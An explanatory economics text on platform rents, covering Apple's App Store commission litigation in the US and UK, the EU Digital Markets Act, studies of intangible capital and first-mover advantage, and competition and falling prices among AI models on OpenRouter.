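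Apple has since halved its commission for some sellers. From 2016 it took 15 percent of a subscription after the subscriber's first year, and it also offered that rate to some video services. Developers earning up to $1 million a year from the App Store got the 15 percent rate around the start of 2021, and news publishers became eligible later that year.

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment option to the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite* and gave a discount of about 20 percent to players who used it. Apple removed the game the same day, and Epic sued. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected nearly all of Epic's claims, because Epic had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist. But she ruled that Apple broke California law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay, and she ordered the company to allow links to outside websites.

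Apple allowed the links in January 2024, after its appeals failed. It then charged a 27 percent commission on purchases customers made within seven days of tapping a link (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026). In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on these purchases. She found that Apple had designed the fee to make linked purchases "economically non-viable", according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

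The arithmetic supports her finding. In a British case, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the payments company Paddle said it charged about 6.5 percent of a sale on average. If an outside payment service cost that much, a developer paying Apple's standard rates would keep these amounts from a $10 sale.

| How the customer pays | Apple's fee | Outside payment cost | Developer keeps |
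|---|---|---|---|
| In the app | $3.00 | $0 | $7.00 |
| Link, January 2024 to April 2025 | $2.70 | $0.65 | $6.65 |
| Link, since the contempt ruling | $0 | $0.65 | $9.35 |
| Link, under Apple's August 2026 proposal | $1.50 | $0.65 | $7.85 |

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Apple in December 2025 but ruled that a complete ban on commissions was too punitive. It said Apple could recover costs that were "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for the links. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports that the court also allowed Apple some compensation for intellectual property used directly in purchases made through them. Apple cannot charge anything until Judge Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate.

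In August 2026 Apple proposed a commission on US app purchases made through links to outside websites, set at 15 percent for standard apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and certain partner programmes, and 5 percent for small developers (MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026)). At these rates, a developer on standard terms would earn less through a link than through Apple's payment system if more than about 11 percent of buyers gave up on the way to the website. For a small developer, who pays Apple 15 percent inside the app, the limit would be about 4 percent.

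Apple said its necessary costs for links to external purchases were essentially zero and pointed to the wider value of its tools and services, according to eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases*. Almost all of the proposed fee would therefore pay for intellectual property and access to users. Epic argues that the fee should be zero. By mid-November 2026, the two companies were still fighting over documents, and the judge had not set a rate.

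The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027. It agreed to decide only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that did not mention the conduct (US Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026)). It will not decide what fee is fair. If Apple wins, it will probably have more freedom to charge for links, although the 2021 order to allow them will remain.

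### How a British tribunal estimated a competitive fee

Rachael Kent, a British academic, sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million people. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled unanimously that Apple had abused its dominance by shutting out rival app stores and payment services and by charging an excessive and unfair commission. To calculate damages, the tribunal had to estimate what Apple would have charged if it had faced competition from October 2015 to November 2024. It treated distributing apps and processing payments inside them as separate services.

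For distribution, the tribunal looked at PC game stores, which compete for developers. The Epic Games Store and the Microsoft Store charged 12 percent. Steam, the market leader, had responded to this competition by cutting its headline rate to 20 percent for its largest customers. The experts on both sides expected perhaps two or three substantial companies to open rival iPhone stores if Apple had let them, and the tribunal thought Apple would have lost between a fifth and half of the market. The tribunal raised the bottom of the 12 to 20 percent range to 15 percent to allow for Apple's brand and quality, and took the midpoint, 17.5 percent, as the competitive rate.

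For payments inside apps, the tribunal compared Apple with Paddle, whose rate is at most 10 percent and averages 6 to 7 percent. It settled on 10 percent, again to allow for Apple's brand and extra features. On a £10 purchase, Apple's 30 percent commission was £3, whereas the competitive fee would have been £1. The tribunal assumed that developers passed half of the £2 overcharge on to customers, so the buyer lost £1.

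The tribunal described parts of this reasoning as "informed guesswork", and the answer depends heavily on which stores it compared with Apple's. It excluded game consoles because each maker controls the only digital store on its machine, and Google Play because Google may also have market power. This makes sense for estimating a competitive price, but it means the answer relies mostly on a few PC stores. Epic's store was losing money while it tried to win business from Steam, so its 12 percent fee may have been too low to last.

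Kent's expert, the economist Hal Singer, used a formal model in which the payment fee depended on Apple's market share. It implied a fee of 9.1 percent if Apple kept half of the market and 21.34 percent if Apple kept 90 percent. The tribunal treated these results only as illustrations.

Apple said the UK ruling on its App Store commissions took "a flawed view of the thriving and competitive app economy" (ARY News, *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*). Kent's lawyers put the damages at £1.2 billion, including interest. In July 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ordered Apple to pay damages with 8 percent simple interest, but it had not yet set the amount, and payment will normally wait until Apple's appeals end. The Court of Appeal has scheduled a single hearing for Apple's request to appeal and the appeal itself (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple scheduled appeal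 bid to challenge UK class action ruling*). British developers are pursuing a separate £785 million claim, which Apple failed to stop in June 2026 (Law360, *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action*).

### Google Play

Android phones have long allowed other app stores, yet Google charged a standard commission of 30 percent in its own store. Most Android phones come with Google's store installed, and people who download apps from elsewhere see security warnings. A platform owner can therefore allow rival stores and still face little competition over fees.

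Epic sued Google as well and won more than it had against Apple. In 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Much of the evidence concerned Google's deals with phone makers and large developers. Apple makes its own phones, so it needed no such deals with phone makers.

According to Apple, as reported by 9to5Mac, Google's rates for linked purchases by August 2026 were 20 percent as standard, 15 percent for certain programmes and 10 percent for subscriptions, and Epic had agreed to them. This description helped Apple present its own proposal as modest. In Britain, Google agreed to pay developers £260 million to settle a claim over its commissions (Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). It has also gone on trial over another claim for more than £1 billion (Law360's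 *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*).

### The owners' defence

Apple argues that its controls protect users' security and privacy and make apps work better, and that its commission pays for tools and distribution. The security argument has some force, since a malicious app can harm people who had no practical way to check it. But Apple lets Mac users install software from outside its store, takes no commission on those sales, and relies on other safeguards, such as scanning programs for known malware. Phones may need stricter protection than computers, but that doesn't mean only one store can provide it. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected Apple's defence because it found the restrictions neither necessary for the claimed benefits nor proportionate to them.

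The argument about tools is stronger. Apple spends money on programming tools and the operating system, and its annual fee is tiny for a large developer. Apple told the tribunal that a developer would be free-riding if it used these tools, gave its app away and then sold content through someone else's payment system. The tribunal replied that Apple had chosen to recover its costs that way. A company that loses one fee has a strong reason to look for another, but Apple's economists had not proposed another way of charging, so the tribunal had no alternative to compare.

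### Who gains when fees fall

Past fee cuts offer some evidence on whether lower fees reach buyers, though they can't be used to test the security argument. Economic theory predicts that many developers will keep the money. Suppose a game company can sell 100 packs of virtual coins at $10 or 115 packs at $8, and an extra pack costs nothing to supply. At a 30 percent commission, the company keeps $700 from the higher price and $644 from the lower one. At 15 percent, it keeps $850 or $782. It earns more at $10 under either commission, so it leaves the price unchanged and keeps everything it saves from the cut.

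The result changes if each sale has a cost. A music service that owes $7 in royalties per subscriber has to charge $10 to cover them if the platform takes a 30 percent commission, but only about $8.24 if it takes 15 percent. Competition among music services might then bring the price down.

Lorin Hitt, Apple's expert in the British case, found that developers did not lower the price of the vast majority of products after Apple's four fee reductions between 2016 and 2021. Singer, working for Kent, concluded that developers passed on at least the full amount of a 2015 change in value-added tax, although he warned that other factors could have affected prices. His other estimates ranged from 50 to about 91 percent, but the tribunal gave them no weight because of errors in his statistics.

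The tribunal also considered a European Commission investigation into music streaming that neither side had paid for. Spotify and Deezer had typically raised their monthly price from €9.99 to €12.99 when they began selling subscriptions through Apple's payment system. The Commission estimated that they passed on 90 to 95 percent of Apple's fee to subscribers.

Hitt's finding and the streaming evidence are compatible, because games have low costs per sale and music services have high ones. The tribunal's 50 percent figure is a compromise between groups that probably behave very differently. For games, which were a large source of App Store revenue, a lower fee would probably at first transfer money from Apple to developers. Players might benefit later if higher earnings lead to more or better games, which a study of prices would not measure.

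### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, so that regulators don't have to prove an abuse each time. It applies to companies the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", including Apple, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their main duties have applied since March 2024 and address most of the means of control described earlier:

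- Apple and Google must allow other app stores and payment systems, and let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.
- Owners of operating systems must let outside products use the same features as their own products, free of charge.
- Gatekeepers must make it easy to change defaults and remove most preinstalled apps.
- They may not favour their own products in rankings or use other firms' private business data to compete with them.

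Gatekeepers can take security measures, but only strictly necessary and proportionate ones. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or up to 20 percent for repeated violations.

Apple let other app stores onto European iPhones in 2024, and Epic opened one that August. Apple's new terms included a charge of €0.50 for each annual installation of an app beyond the first million. The developer of a free app with three million annual installations could owe €1 million a year without selling anything. Developers could avoid this charge by keeping Apple's old terms, but then they could not use other stores. Apple also delayed some new features in Europe, blaming the Digital Markets Act's requirement to open them to other companies' products.

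In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple appealed, and in June it announced new terms to comply with the Act. These changed what Apple charged for, but its fees on outside purchases could still reach 20 percent.

Developers again seem to have kept most of the savings from lower fees in Europe, at least at first. In a 2025 study funded by Apple, the consulting firm Analysis Group found that developers who paid lower commissions under the European terms kept prices the same or raised them on about nine in ten products. The study covered only the months around the change, too short a time to show whether lower fees attract new developers or force existing ones to compete harder on price.

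## How much of the profit is rent, and how long early leaders have kept it

Developers seem to have kept most of the money when Apple cut its commissions, but that doesn't show whether the commissions were rent. That depends on what Apple would have done for less money. If it would have built and run the same App Store for half as much, the other half was economic rent. If it would have built a worse store, or none, some of that half was quasi-rent.

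### Profit, markups and supply

One way to look for rent is to compare a company's profit with its cost of capital, the return its investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company has $100 million invested, its investors require 10 percent, and it earns $25 million a year. The investors require $10 million of that, and the other $15 million looks like rent. But accountants usually treat research as a running expense, so the $100 million may leave out much of what the company spent on its product. If the company also holds $150 million of software that its accounts don't show, its capital is $250 million, its investors require the whole $25 million, and there is no rent.

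Markups, which compare a product's price with the cost of supplying one more unit, are a worse guide to rent in software because they leave out development costs. If a company charges a million subscribers $10 each and serving each one costs $1, its price is ten times that cost and it has $9 million left. But if it spends $12 million on development, it loses $3 million.

The most direct test for rent is to cut the payment and see whether supply falls. Apple halved its commission for small developers and kept the App Store open, so it didn't need 30 percent from them to keep running a store it had already built. Nobody can observe whether Apple would have built the store if, in 2007, it had expected lower fees. The tribunal in *Kent v. Apple* avoided this problem by estimating a competitive fee, but even a competitive price can include rent, as it does on Ricardo's best plot.

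### Counting research and software as capital

Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, estimated how much of American companies' apparent rent is really a return on intangible capital, such as research and methods of organising work. They wanted to explain why investment has been weak even though investors value companies at far more than it would cost to replace their buildings and machines, which should encourage companies to buy more of both. Either the companies own valuable assets that the usual figures miss, or they earn rents that more buildings and machines would not increase.

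Intangible capital is expensive to hold because it loses value quickly. Crouzet and Eberly estimate that in 2015 a dollar of physical capital had to earn about 13 cents a year to cover its loss of value and the investors' return, while a dollar of intangible capital had to earn about 30 cents. A hypothetical company with $100 million of physical capital and $50 million of intangible capital has $100 million a year to divide among its workers, its capital and any rent.

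| Amounts in $ million | Ignoring intangible capital | Counting intangible capital |
|---|---|---|
| Income to divide | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of physical capital | 13 | 13 |
| Cost of intangible capital | 0 | 15 |
| Rent | 27 | 12 |

Crouzet and Eberly found that rents at American corporations outside finance rose from 1.5 percent of value added in 1985 to 7.7 percent in 2015. Value added is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. The economist Simcha Barkai had found an increase about twice as large, 13.5 percentage points, over almost the same period.

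Rents were higher among listed technology companies, most of them in software and information technology. They averaged 4.4 percent of value added from 1985 to 2000 and 11 percent from 2001 to 2017. These figures count research as capital, so investment in research doesn't explain the increase. But they cover the whole sector, and platforms are only part of it.

The estimates also depend on what counts as investment. When Crouzet and Eberly included spending on organisation, rents across all listed companies after 2001 fell from 8.7 to 4.9 percent of value added. They assumed that 30 percent of overheads such as marketing and management, excluding research, was investment. A platform that pays people to join may record much of the expense as marketing, and if more than 30 percent of it has lasting value, the platform's true rent is lower than estimated. But a user who joins because friends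 are already there costs the platform nothing, so the profit from that user counts as rent, which is consistent with George's view.

Economists who count intangibles in similar ways still disagree about the stock-market value left after subtracting tangible and intangible investment. Chiu, Jagannathan, Lin and Tseng (2023) argue that most of it is economic rent. Studies of listed companies leave out money that investors lost in startups that failed before going public, so some of what looks like rent may be quasi-rent.

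### Superstar firms

Large companies may also earn high profits because they are better at what they do. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used American census data from 1982 onward, covering six broad sectors. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and larger firms had higher markups. But the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation.

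They attribute this to tougher competition. If customers can easily compare prices online, more of them will choose the most productive firm. Suppose that firm can serve a customer for $6 and the next best for $9. It can charge just under $9, win the customer and make almost $3 in profit. Ricardo's landlord collects the difference in yield between two plots in the same way. The profit is quasi-rent if the firm had to invest to cut its costs, as Walmart did in its stock-management systems. It is closer to economic rent if the advantage came from users who joined without much effort by the firm.

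Autor and colleagues mention network effects as a related explanation for the dominance of Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber. They doubt that weak antitrust enforcement was the main cause of concentration, because Europe had similar trends despite stricter enforcement.

Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration*, agree about the 1990s but not about later years. They found that after 2000, concentration went together with lower investment, higher prices and slower productivity growth, and leaders became more entrenched. A company can win customers by being better and later use its size to keep rivals out, so its early success is poor evidence about the source of its current profit.

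### Why the distinction matters for digital services taxes

In 2018 the European Union, Britain and Spain each proposed a digital services tax on large platforms' revenue from activities such as advertising and connecting buyers with sellers. Britain's took effect in 2020 at 2 percent. In *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* (2019), Cui and Hashimzade defended such taxes by comparing them with the royalties that governments charge for extracting oil or minerals.

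Cui and Hashimzade imagine a search company with servers in one country that sells advertisements to businesses in another, aimed at users in a third. The company could move its servers, but it couldn't earn the profit from these advertisements without those users. Serving them doesn't reduce what it can earn elsewhere, because a search algorithm can work in many countries at once. They conclude that the users' country has the first claim to tax the profit.

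This argument is about where the profit arises, and it would apply equally to quasi-rent. Suppose a platform costs $100 million to build and has a one in four chance of success. If it succeeds, its future profits are worth $420 million today, and if it fails, they are worth nothing. The average is $105 million, so the platform is worth building. A 10 percent tax on the profits lowers the average to $94.5 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody builds it. If the government imposed the same tax unexpectedly after the platform had succeeded, the owner would keep running it.

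A tax on rent alone would avoid this problem by refunding 10 percent of the original outlay, whether the platform succeeded or failed. Investors would put in $90 million after the refund and get back an average of $94.5 million. Cui and Hashimzade acknowledge that a digital services tax falls on quasi-rent and may discourage investment, as mining royalties do. They add that few countries compensate businesses for final losses, so real taxes on profit have a similar flaw.

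They also argue that platforms spend much of their money luring users from one another, which does little for anyone else. Discouraging that spending might do no harm. On this view, some platform investment is rent-seeking, but the argument is less convincing for money spent on better software.

A tax on revenue also takes very different shares of companies' profits. At 2 percent of revenue, a platform that makes $50 of profit on every $100 of sales pays 4 percent of its profit, while one that makes $5 pays 40 percent. Cui and Hashimzade point out that the distortion is smaller when serving another customer costs almost nothing. Such a platform has no reason to change its prices, just as the game company in the earlier example had none when its commission fell. Google and Amazon nevertheless added charges for British advertisers and sellers after the tax began. Either serving those customers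 had significant costs, or the companies had not been charging as much as they could.

### Why arriving first can help

Investors who hope for rent often assume that they have to be early. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, identify four possible sources of first-mover advantage:

- The company keeps its technology to itself through patents, secrecy or faster learning.
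- It takes something scarce, such as a good location or a place in customers' minds.
- Its customers face switching costs.
- It benefits from network effects.

They recommend being suspicious when someone claims a first-mover advantage without saying which of these produces it. Followers have advantages too, since they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, hire its staff and sell to customers who already understand the product. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and copied 60 percent of them within four years.

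Competitors also arrive sooner than they once did. In a study of 46 major products, the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Another study found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that.

Network effects can help or hurt a pioneer. Among 45 office products and consumer durables, pioneers survived for less time on average where network effects were stronger, possibly because customers wait to see which product others will choose. Stronger network effects did help pioneers whose products were radical or technically advanced. Later research found that the effect depended on compatibility. Stronger network effects helped pioneers survive when new versions worked with old ones but rival products didn't work with each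 other, and hurt them when new versions didn't work with old ones but rival products were compatible.

Even where pioneers do well, entering early may not be the cause. A company with excellent engineers may be more likely both to enter first and to succeed whenever it enters.

### The pioneers that surveys left out

Early studies reported large advantages for pioneers, with an average market share of about 30 percent. Many of these studies used a database of surviving businesses, which excluded failed pioneers. The businesses described their own history, and 52 percent called themselves pioneers.

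Golder and Tellis (1993) corrected for this in *Pioneer Advantage* by reading publications from the time each product appeared. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine Financial World described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description that a reader today might think referred to McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories and analysed 36 in detail. Of the 36, 17 were fairly recent consumer products and 12 came from a published list of markets with long-lasting leaders. The other seven had famous pioneers, so the selection favoured pioneers. They defined a pioneer as the first company to sell in a category, and an early leader as the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

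| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Survivor bias explains about half of the gap between this 10 percent share and the 30 percent in earlier studies. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 percent. Adding the 17 failures, each with a share of zero, brings the average down to 10 percent. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from companies that wrongly called themselves pioneers.

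Golder and Tellis found that early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers. The gap was five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. MITS sold personal computers in 1975. IBM entered in 1981 and led the market at the time of their study. Golder and Tellis attribute the success of early leaders to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

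The comparison is biased in favor of early leaders, however, because a company counts as one only if it has already overtaken its rivals, whereas a pioneer counts from its first sale. Many other companies probably entered five or ten years after the pioneer, spent heavily and failed, so the 8 percent failure rate can't be used to estimate the risk for a company that decides to enter second. It does suggest that companies that reach scale early often keep their position.

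Lieberman and Montgomery also dispute some of the categories. Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, after 3M's Thermofax, but it was the pioneer if the category is plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis reply that every leader becomes a pioneer if the categories are narrow enough. Reclassifying Xerox alone would raise the share of pioneers that still led from 4 in 36 to 5 in 36, or 14 percent.

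The study measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that sold its business at a good price may count as a failure. It also left out products that never caught on, whose pioneers presumably did worse. Few of its categories had strong network effects, so its results may not apply to platforms.

### Counting failed platforms

David Yoffie, Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano studied platforms from 1995 to 2015, drawing the successful ones from Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2019). They found 43 successful platform companies and 209 American platforms that had competed with them and failed. In an article carried by BusinessDay, they compared the rush to be first with a land grab and reported that the successful platforms had twice the operating profits of conventional companies.

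Of the 252 platforms, 43 (17 percent) succeeded. If each platform had cost the same to build, each success would have to return almost six times its cost for investors as a group to break even. Much of a successful platform's profit could then be quasi-rent that offsets the losses on failed platforms.

But 83 percent is not a true failure rate. The researchers looked for as many failures as they could find, and small startups that closed quietly are easy to miss. They also counted only very large companies as successes, which leaves out profitable platforms in small markets. BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, did its own count and found a similar rate, with fewer than 15 percent of business ecosystems lasting in the long run. Neither figure separates the first entrant in each market from later ones.

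Yoffie and his colleagues found that failed platforms had often charged the wrong side of the market, failed to win users' trust, dismissed competitors too soon or entered too late. eBay made more than one of these mistakes in China. It bought the country's leading auction site in 2003, but Alibaba launched a rival, Taobao, that charged sellers nothing and held buyers' payments until the goods arrived. By the end of 2006, eBay had given up running its own site there.

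### How leaders fall

A rival can attack a leader by bundling a similar product with something customers already use, as Microsoft did to Netscape. Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne called this "platform envelopment". RealNetworks led the early market for playing audio and video over the internet, but Microsoft then included its own media player with Windows and streaming software with its server system.

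The rival's version can be worse and still limit what the leader can charge. Suppose people value the leader's player at $30 and the free one that comes with their computer at $22. The leader's player is then worth only $8 more to them, so the leader can charge at most $8. Microsoft also didn't need to attract users one by one, because almost everyone who wanted a media player already had Windows. In 2005 it agreed to pay RealNetworks $761 million to settle an antitrust case, but by then RealNetworks had lost its lead.

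A better product can also overcome a rival's network effects. Feng Zhu and Marco Iansiti built a model in which an entrant's chances depend on how strongly games attract players and how much players care about games not yet released. They applied it to Microsoft's Xbox, which arrived about a year after Sony's PlayStation 2, and estimated that the Xbox was slightly better and that network effects were too weak to protect Sony's lead indefinitely. The PlayStation 2 still outsold the first Xbox about six to one, so a lead that is weak in theory can last for a whole generation of consoles. Microsoft competed with Sony on much more equal terms in the next generation.

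Evidence from other products also suggests that quality can matter more than timing. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, by Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), found that pioneers did better where customers wanted variety and worse where customers cared mainly about quality. Pioneers also had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. *Late Mover Advantage*, by Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), found that innovative latecomers could grow faster than the pioneer and slow its growth. Latecomers that offered nothing new did worse than the pioneer.

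### Symbian and Windows

Symbian, the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones, lost its lead when the technology changed. The first Symbian smartphones appeared around 2000, and about half of all smartphones sold in 2008 still used the system. Apple had released the iPhone in 2007, and phones with Google's Android followed. In 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone.

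Symbian's large user base gave it little protection. Many owners of Symbian phones mainly used the built-in functions, so they had few apps to lose by switching. Apple and Google also had computing experience that became more valuable as phones turned into small computers. *Success Factors of Mobile Business Ecosystems* (Winter, 2014), a thesis by a former Nokia strategist, identified eight factors that Apple, Google and Microsoft shared as they replaced the old leaders. But Microsoft had largely abandoned phones within about three years, so those factors can't have been enough for lasting success.

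Windows kept its position much longer. Personal computer operating systems such as MS-DOS and Mac OS spread in the early 1980s, and about a decade later Windows had around 90 percent of the market. It still runs most personal computers. New versions of Windows could usually run programs written for older ones, which rival systems generally could not run. Network effects helped pioneers survive under these conditions, though Windows was not the first system of its kind. Businesses that used Windows also faced high switching costs.

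In Communications of the ACM, Cusumano argued that platforms with strong network effects should be harder to dislodge than hit products, but that their owners still risk missing a new technology while serving existing customers. Microsoft's record fits both points, since it kept the personal computer market but failed in phones, where its existing programs were of little use. Whether Windows lasted depends on whether the market is defined as personal computers or all computing devices.

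### The life cycle of a concentrated industry

Many industries begin with a rush of new firms, lose most of them in a shakeout and end up with a few large ones. American carmaking did this in the first half of the twentieth century. In a model of this process, Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, assume that small firms enter partly for the chance to become large. With the number of competitors held steady, a small firm is worth:

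(*π* + *λW*)/(*r* + *λ*)

Here *π* is the small firm's annual profit, *λ* is the annual rate at which it makes a breakthrough, *W* is its value if it becomes a large firm, and *r* is the annual return investors require. Suppose the small firm loses $1 million a year, its breakthrough rate is 5 percent a year, a large firm is worth $50 million, and investors require 10 percent. The small firm is then worth (−1 + 0.05 × 50)/(0.10 + 0.05), or $10 million, despite its losses. If a large firm were worth only $20 million, the small firm would be worth nothing and nobody would pay to start one.

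The large firm's profits are partly quasi-rent, because small firms enter in the hope of earning them. Beraja and Buera conclude that where success makes a firm vastly larger, a government can wait to see whether the industry becomes too concentrated and then support small competitors. Firms expect this support, so it affects their decisions years earlier.

They compared this idea with data on venture-funded firms in 155 American digital and AI industries. In the median industry, a firm near the top of the size range (the 90th percentile) was 40 times as large as one near the bottom (the 10th). In carmaking, the ratio was 33 when the industry had the most firms. By this measure, most digital industries need early intervention less than carmaking did at a similar stage.

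The case for waiting is weaker if nobody believes the government will act later. Beraja and Buera accept that a government that can't commit to acting later would have to support small firms earlier too, although most of the support should still come late. Their model also can't show how long leaders last, because it considers only cases in which large firms never leave the industry, which excludes cases like Symbian. Data on venture-funded firms may also miss products that established companies build with their own money, which matters in AI because companies such as Google compete with startups.

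### The fall in software shares in 2026

Investors had to judge how long software companies' positions would last when AI made programs much cheaper to write. In early February 2026, Anthropic released tools that let its Claude model do more office work, including legal work. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which own the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, each lost more than a tenth of their market value in a day. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell further, and shares in business software companies such as Salesforce also fell. Later that month, IBM lost more than a tenth of its market value in a day after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use.

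These companies depended on different advantages. IBM's customers keep old systems partly because rewriting them is slow and risky, so AI that rewrites code directly reduces their switching costs. Thomson Reuters and RELX have data that rivals can't easily copy, including their editors' notes on court decisions, but this did not spare them from the first fall. Much of the law is public, and investors may have feared that AI could give lawyers good enough answers without the notes.

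Slower expected growth can cause a fall of that size even if investors expect every customer to stay. The platform valued earlier, with growth of 3 percent and a required return of 8 percent, was worth 20 times its next year's income. If investors came to expect growth of 2 percent, it would be worth about 16.7 times that income, a fall of 17 percent.

The marketing author Seth Godin argued in *Disposable software*, a 2026 post on Seth's Blog, that new software is now often easier to write than old software is to maintain, but that networks persist. He offered no figures, and the February falls in share prices are a poor test of his claim because Thomson Reuters and RELX had valuable data but only weak network effects. A lawyer gains little when other lawyers subscribe to Westlaw, for example. A better test would compare marketplaces with software companies that had similar growth and share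 prices before February, and would look at customer renewals and fees as well as share prices.

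## Turnover, prices and switching among AI models

The AI models that alarmed investors in software companies rarely keep their lead for long. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one API, the ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. OpenRouter publishes how much its customers use each model, so economists can study a market in which most sellers keep such figures private.

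### Who is in the data and who is missing

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 and its daily token usage from January 2025. It also uses Microsoft Azure records of how much each business customer used each model up to June 2025. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI models. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives relies on OpenRouter alone and reports the same pattern of entry, falling prices and turnover.

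OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. The data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, ChatGPT subscribers, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1 percent.

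OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses. The Azure records cover larger and more established firms, but Azure did not sell Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini in those years.

### Entry and the fall in prices

During 2025 the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from about 250 to 650, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Most of the new developers released open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, had stayed at ten since April. The number of hosts, companies that run models for customers, rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. A host can sell an open-weight model without training anything, and at least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models.

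Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model matching the original GPT-4 on standard tests fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. By comparison, long-distance phone calls became about 90 percent cheaper in the 15 years after deregulation in the 1990s. A passage from the paper's 2026 version, reproduced in the blogger asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the fall to smaller models that can now do the same work, more efficient chips and software for running models, and competition among sellers. Of these, only competition necessarily reduces a seller's rent, because even a monopolist may lower its price when its costs fall.

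However, the average price customers paid per token did not fall a thousandfold. Throughout 2025 they paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million tokens it generated. As old abilities became cheap, customers moved to better models. Developers of closed models seldom cut the price of an existing model and often released a better one at the same price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

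*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent. This nearly fivefold fall is much smaller than the thousandfold fall Demirer and colleagues found, mainly because the index covers the whole market, whereas they tracked the lowest price for a fixed level of ability.

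Cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much (0.2 × 10 = 2). The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may therefore rise even as token prices fall.

### Why cheap open-weight models did not take over

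Open-weight models would have won most of the market if customers cared only about price and test scores. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and estimated that an open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed one of the same measured ability (a difference of about 2 in the natural logarithm of price).

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25 percent in both January and December 2025. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 percent, but their weekly figures show a peak of about 45 percent in August. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens on average and brought in more than 95 percent of the revenue, even though open-weight models typically matched the best closed ones within three to six months.

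Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on tests. Moving them all to the open-weight models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Extending this result to the whole market, they estimated savings of about $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate assumes that buyers elsewhere resemble OpenRouter's, and the savings are real only if the tests measure what customers need.

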